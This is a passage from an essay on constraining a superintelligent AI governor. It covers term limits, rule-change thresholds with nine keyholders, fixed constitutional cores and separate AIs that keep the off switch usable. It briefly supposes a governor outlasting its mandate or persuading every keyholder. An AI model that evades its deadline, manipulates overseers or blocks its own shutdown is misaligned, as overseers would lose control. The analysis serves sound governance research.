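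A deadline limits how long people must live with a mistake and reduces the risk of a disaster. If a governor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going badly wrong each year, the chance that it does so is about 18% over 200 years and about 63% over 1,000 years. But a deadline does nothing about domination before it arrives, since a slave whose master must free him in ten years is still subject to that master until then.

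Somebody also has to enforce the deadline. Rost points out that a Roman dictator who stayed on faced political consequences and the loss of his reputation, and that emergency powers have tended to grow and persist wherever such pressures weakened. Julius Caesar eventually held the office for life. A superintelligence might have nothing to fear from anyone when its term ended.

Goertzel's deadline wouldn't necessarily end rule by machines either, because the Nanny has to hand over to a more intelligent AI. Until then, it has to prevent technologies that threaten its work, and an AI able to replace it sounds like one. People would therefore have to develop the successor while the Nanny was under orders to stop dangerous research. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* gives a related objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argue that making even a temporary guardian safe would mean solving most,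 if not all, of the problems of building a friendly AI. If they are right, a deadline hardly makes the project easier, though it does make it less frightening.

A fixed date could also come too early, while the danger remained. Yudkowsky's governor avoids this by fading away when nobody needs it, but the governor presumably decides when that is. Rost's arrangement leaves the decision with people by requiring them to renew the mandate periodically. It is probably the best of these versions, because the governor has to stop unless people choose to keep it.

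A vote on whether to keep such limits might not mean much after a century in which nobody had needed locks, courts or fire brigades. People would renew the mandate every time because they no longer knew how to live without it. To keep the vote meaningful, they would have to go on training firefighters even if there were no fires, and voters might elect candidates who promised to end the funding.

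### If the rules can change, who changes them?

These conditions conflict. People can challenge a rule only if it can be changed, and then somebody has the power to change it and might abuse that power. If nobody can change the rule, nobody has that power, but any mistake in the rule is permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests, for example, that a world government's constitution could last extremely long if AI helped to lock it in and no rival states remained to compete with it.

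In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to let a "Last Judge" look at the future an AI plans and accept or reject it. He imagines Americans in 1800 looking at America in 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. A judge from 1800 might have rejected the present, and rules permanently built into matter in 1800 would have prevented it without any judge.

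He therefore wanted the AI to begin with as few irreversible steps as possible. He decided against giving each person a separate extrapolated wish at the start, because the programmers would then have to get the permanent rules for how those wishes interact right on the first try. He even became wary of requiring compromise, because people who have to compromise about everything also have to compromise about how to end that requirement, and so may never end it.

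Pettit's condition makes changeable rules look less dangerous than the dilemma suggests. If everybody shares the power to change them equally, no one has a master, or at least no single person is anyone's master. But built-in prevention makes a majority much stronger than it is in an ordinary democracy. The folding bus seats would have been just as impossible to disobey if most voters in Montgomery had chosen them. A majority could also vote to remove a protection, for example by letting lasers burn the houses of people it disliked.

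The usual answer is to make change possible but difficult. Suppose nine people hold keys to the rules, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. The honest ones always support good changes and oppose bad ones, and the corrupt ones do the reverse.

| Keyholders who must agree | Chance that corrupt keyholders can force a bad change | Chance that they can block a good change |
|---|---|---|
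| 5 of 9 | About 1 in 1,100 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 7 of 9 | About 1 in 330,000 | About 5% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 in a billion | About 61% |

Requiring five keys to change the rules makes that power fairly safe from abuse. Requiring nine makes it almost perfectly safe, but the rules become close to permanent. The right number depends on whether adopting a bad rule would be worse than being stuck with an old one. As with the network of watchers, these estimates hold only if the keyholders decide independently, and a superintelligence that could persuade all nine of anything would make the threshold irrelevant.

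### A small fixed core

Several designers try to avoid the dilemma by treating different rules differently. Beltoft and colleagues would keep commitments based on human rights and democratic values relatively fixed and let citizens revise the rest. They argue that a constitution stops constraining anyone if it changes too easily and comes to misrepresent its society if it changes too little.

They also want the document to record disagreement. If informed discussion still leaves whole groups divided over values, the text would give the minority's version beside the majority's, with equal standing. Later citizens could then adopt the alternative, and could see whether one group had lost every time. In a computer simulation, Beltoft and colleagues' process withstood a citizenry that was half malicious. However, they assumed that people of good intent held 75% of the seats on the deciding body,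 and getting such a body is much of the problem.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) applies two levels of rules to software agents that run buildings. Ordinary rules cover matters such as the permitted temperature range, which a tenant's agent may relax by up to one degree. Higher rules, which are harder to amend, limit how far such permissions can go. A separate system that simulates the building's physics enforces both levels.

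A scheme for lasers could work the same way. The core might forbid any beam from burning a house with an unwilling person inside, while each town decided how strong beams may be, who may strip paint and who may authorise a rescue. People would then have written most of the rules they encountered, and could correct most of the mistakes.

The core of permanent rules has to be small for this to work. If each rule has a 2% chance of containing a serious mistake, a core of three rules has about a 6% chance of containing at least one, and a core of twenty has about a 33% chance. But short rules leave more to whoever decides what "unwilling" means, and more precise wording isn't always available. For example, the paper on hardware limits describes a rule that future rules must not favour particular states as hard to state in precise technical terms.

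The core could instead protect people's ability to change everything else. It would stop the governor from interfering with speech, assembly, votes or its own off switch, much as a Roman dictator could do almost anything except alter the constitution. This addresses the central republican complaint, because a governor under these limits would find it much harder to protect a bad rule from its critics. But such a core alone would let a majority switch the governor off and leave a minority undefended. A better core would probably also forbid a few of the worst harms, even though nobody could ever revise those prohibitions.

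Something has to enforce the core against the governor. In the scheme for buildings, a system separate from the agents it checks does this. Under a Sysop, it is hard to see what such a system could be made of, since even the off switch would be SysopMatter. A fixed core could therefore restrain only a governor that didn't run everything. Rost thinks any workable proposal would need several AIs that check one another, which is close to Peterson and colleagues' network of watchers. One group of AIs might keep lasers from burning houses, and another, with its own hardware, might only make sure people could still switch off the first.
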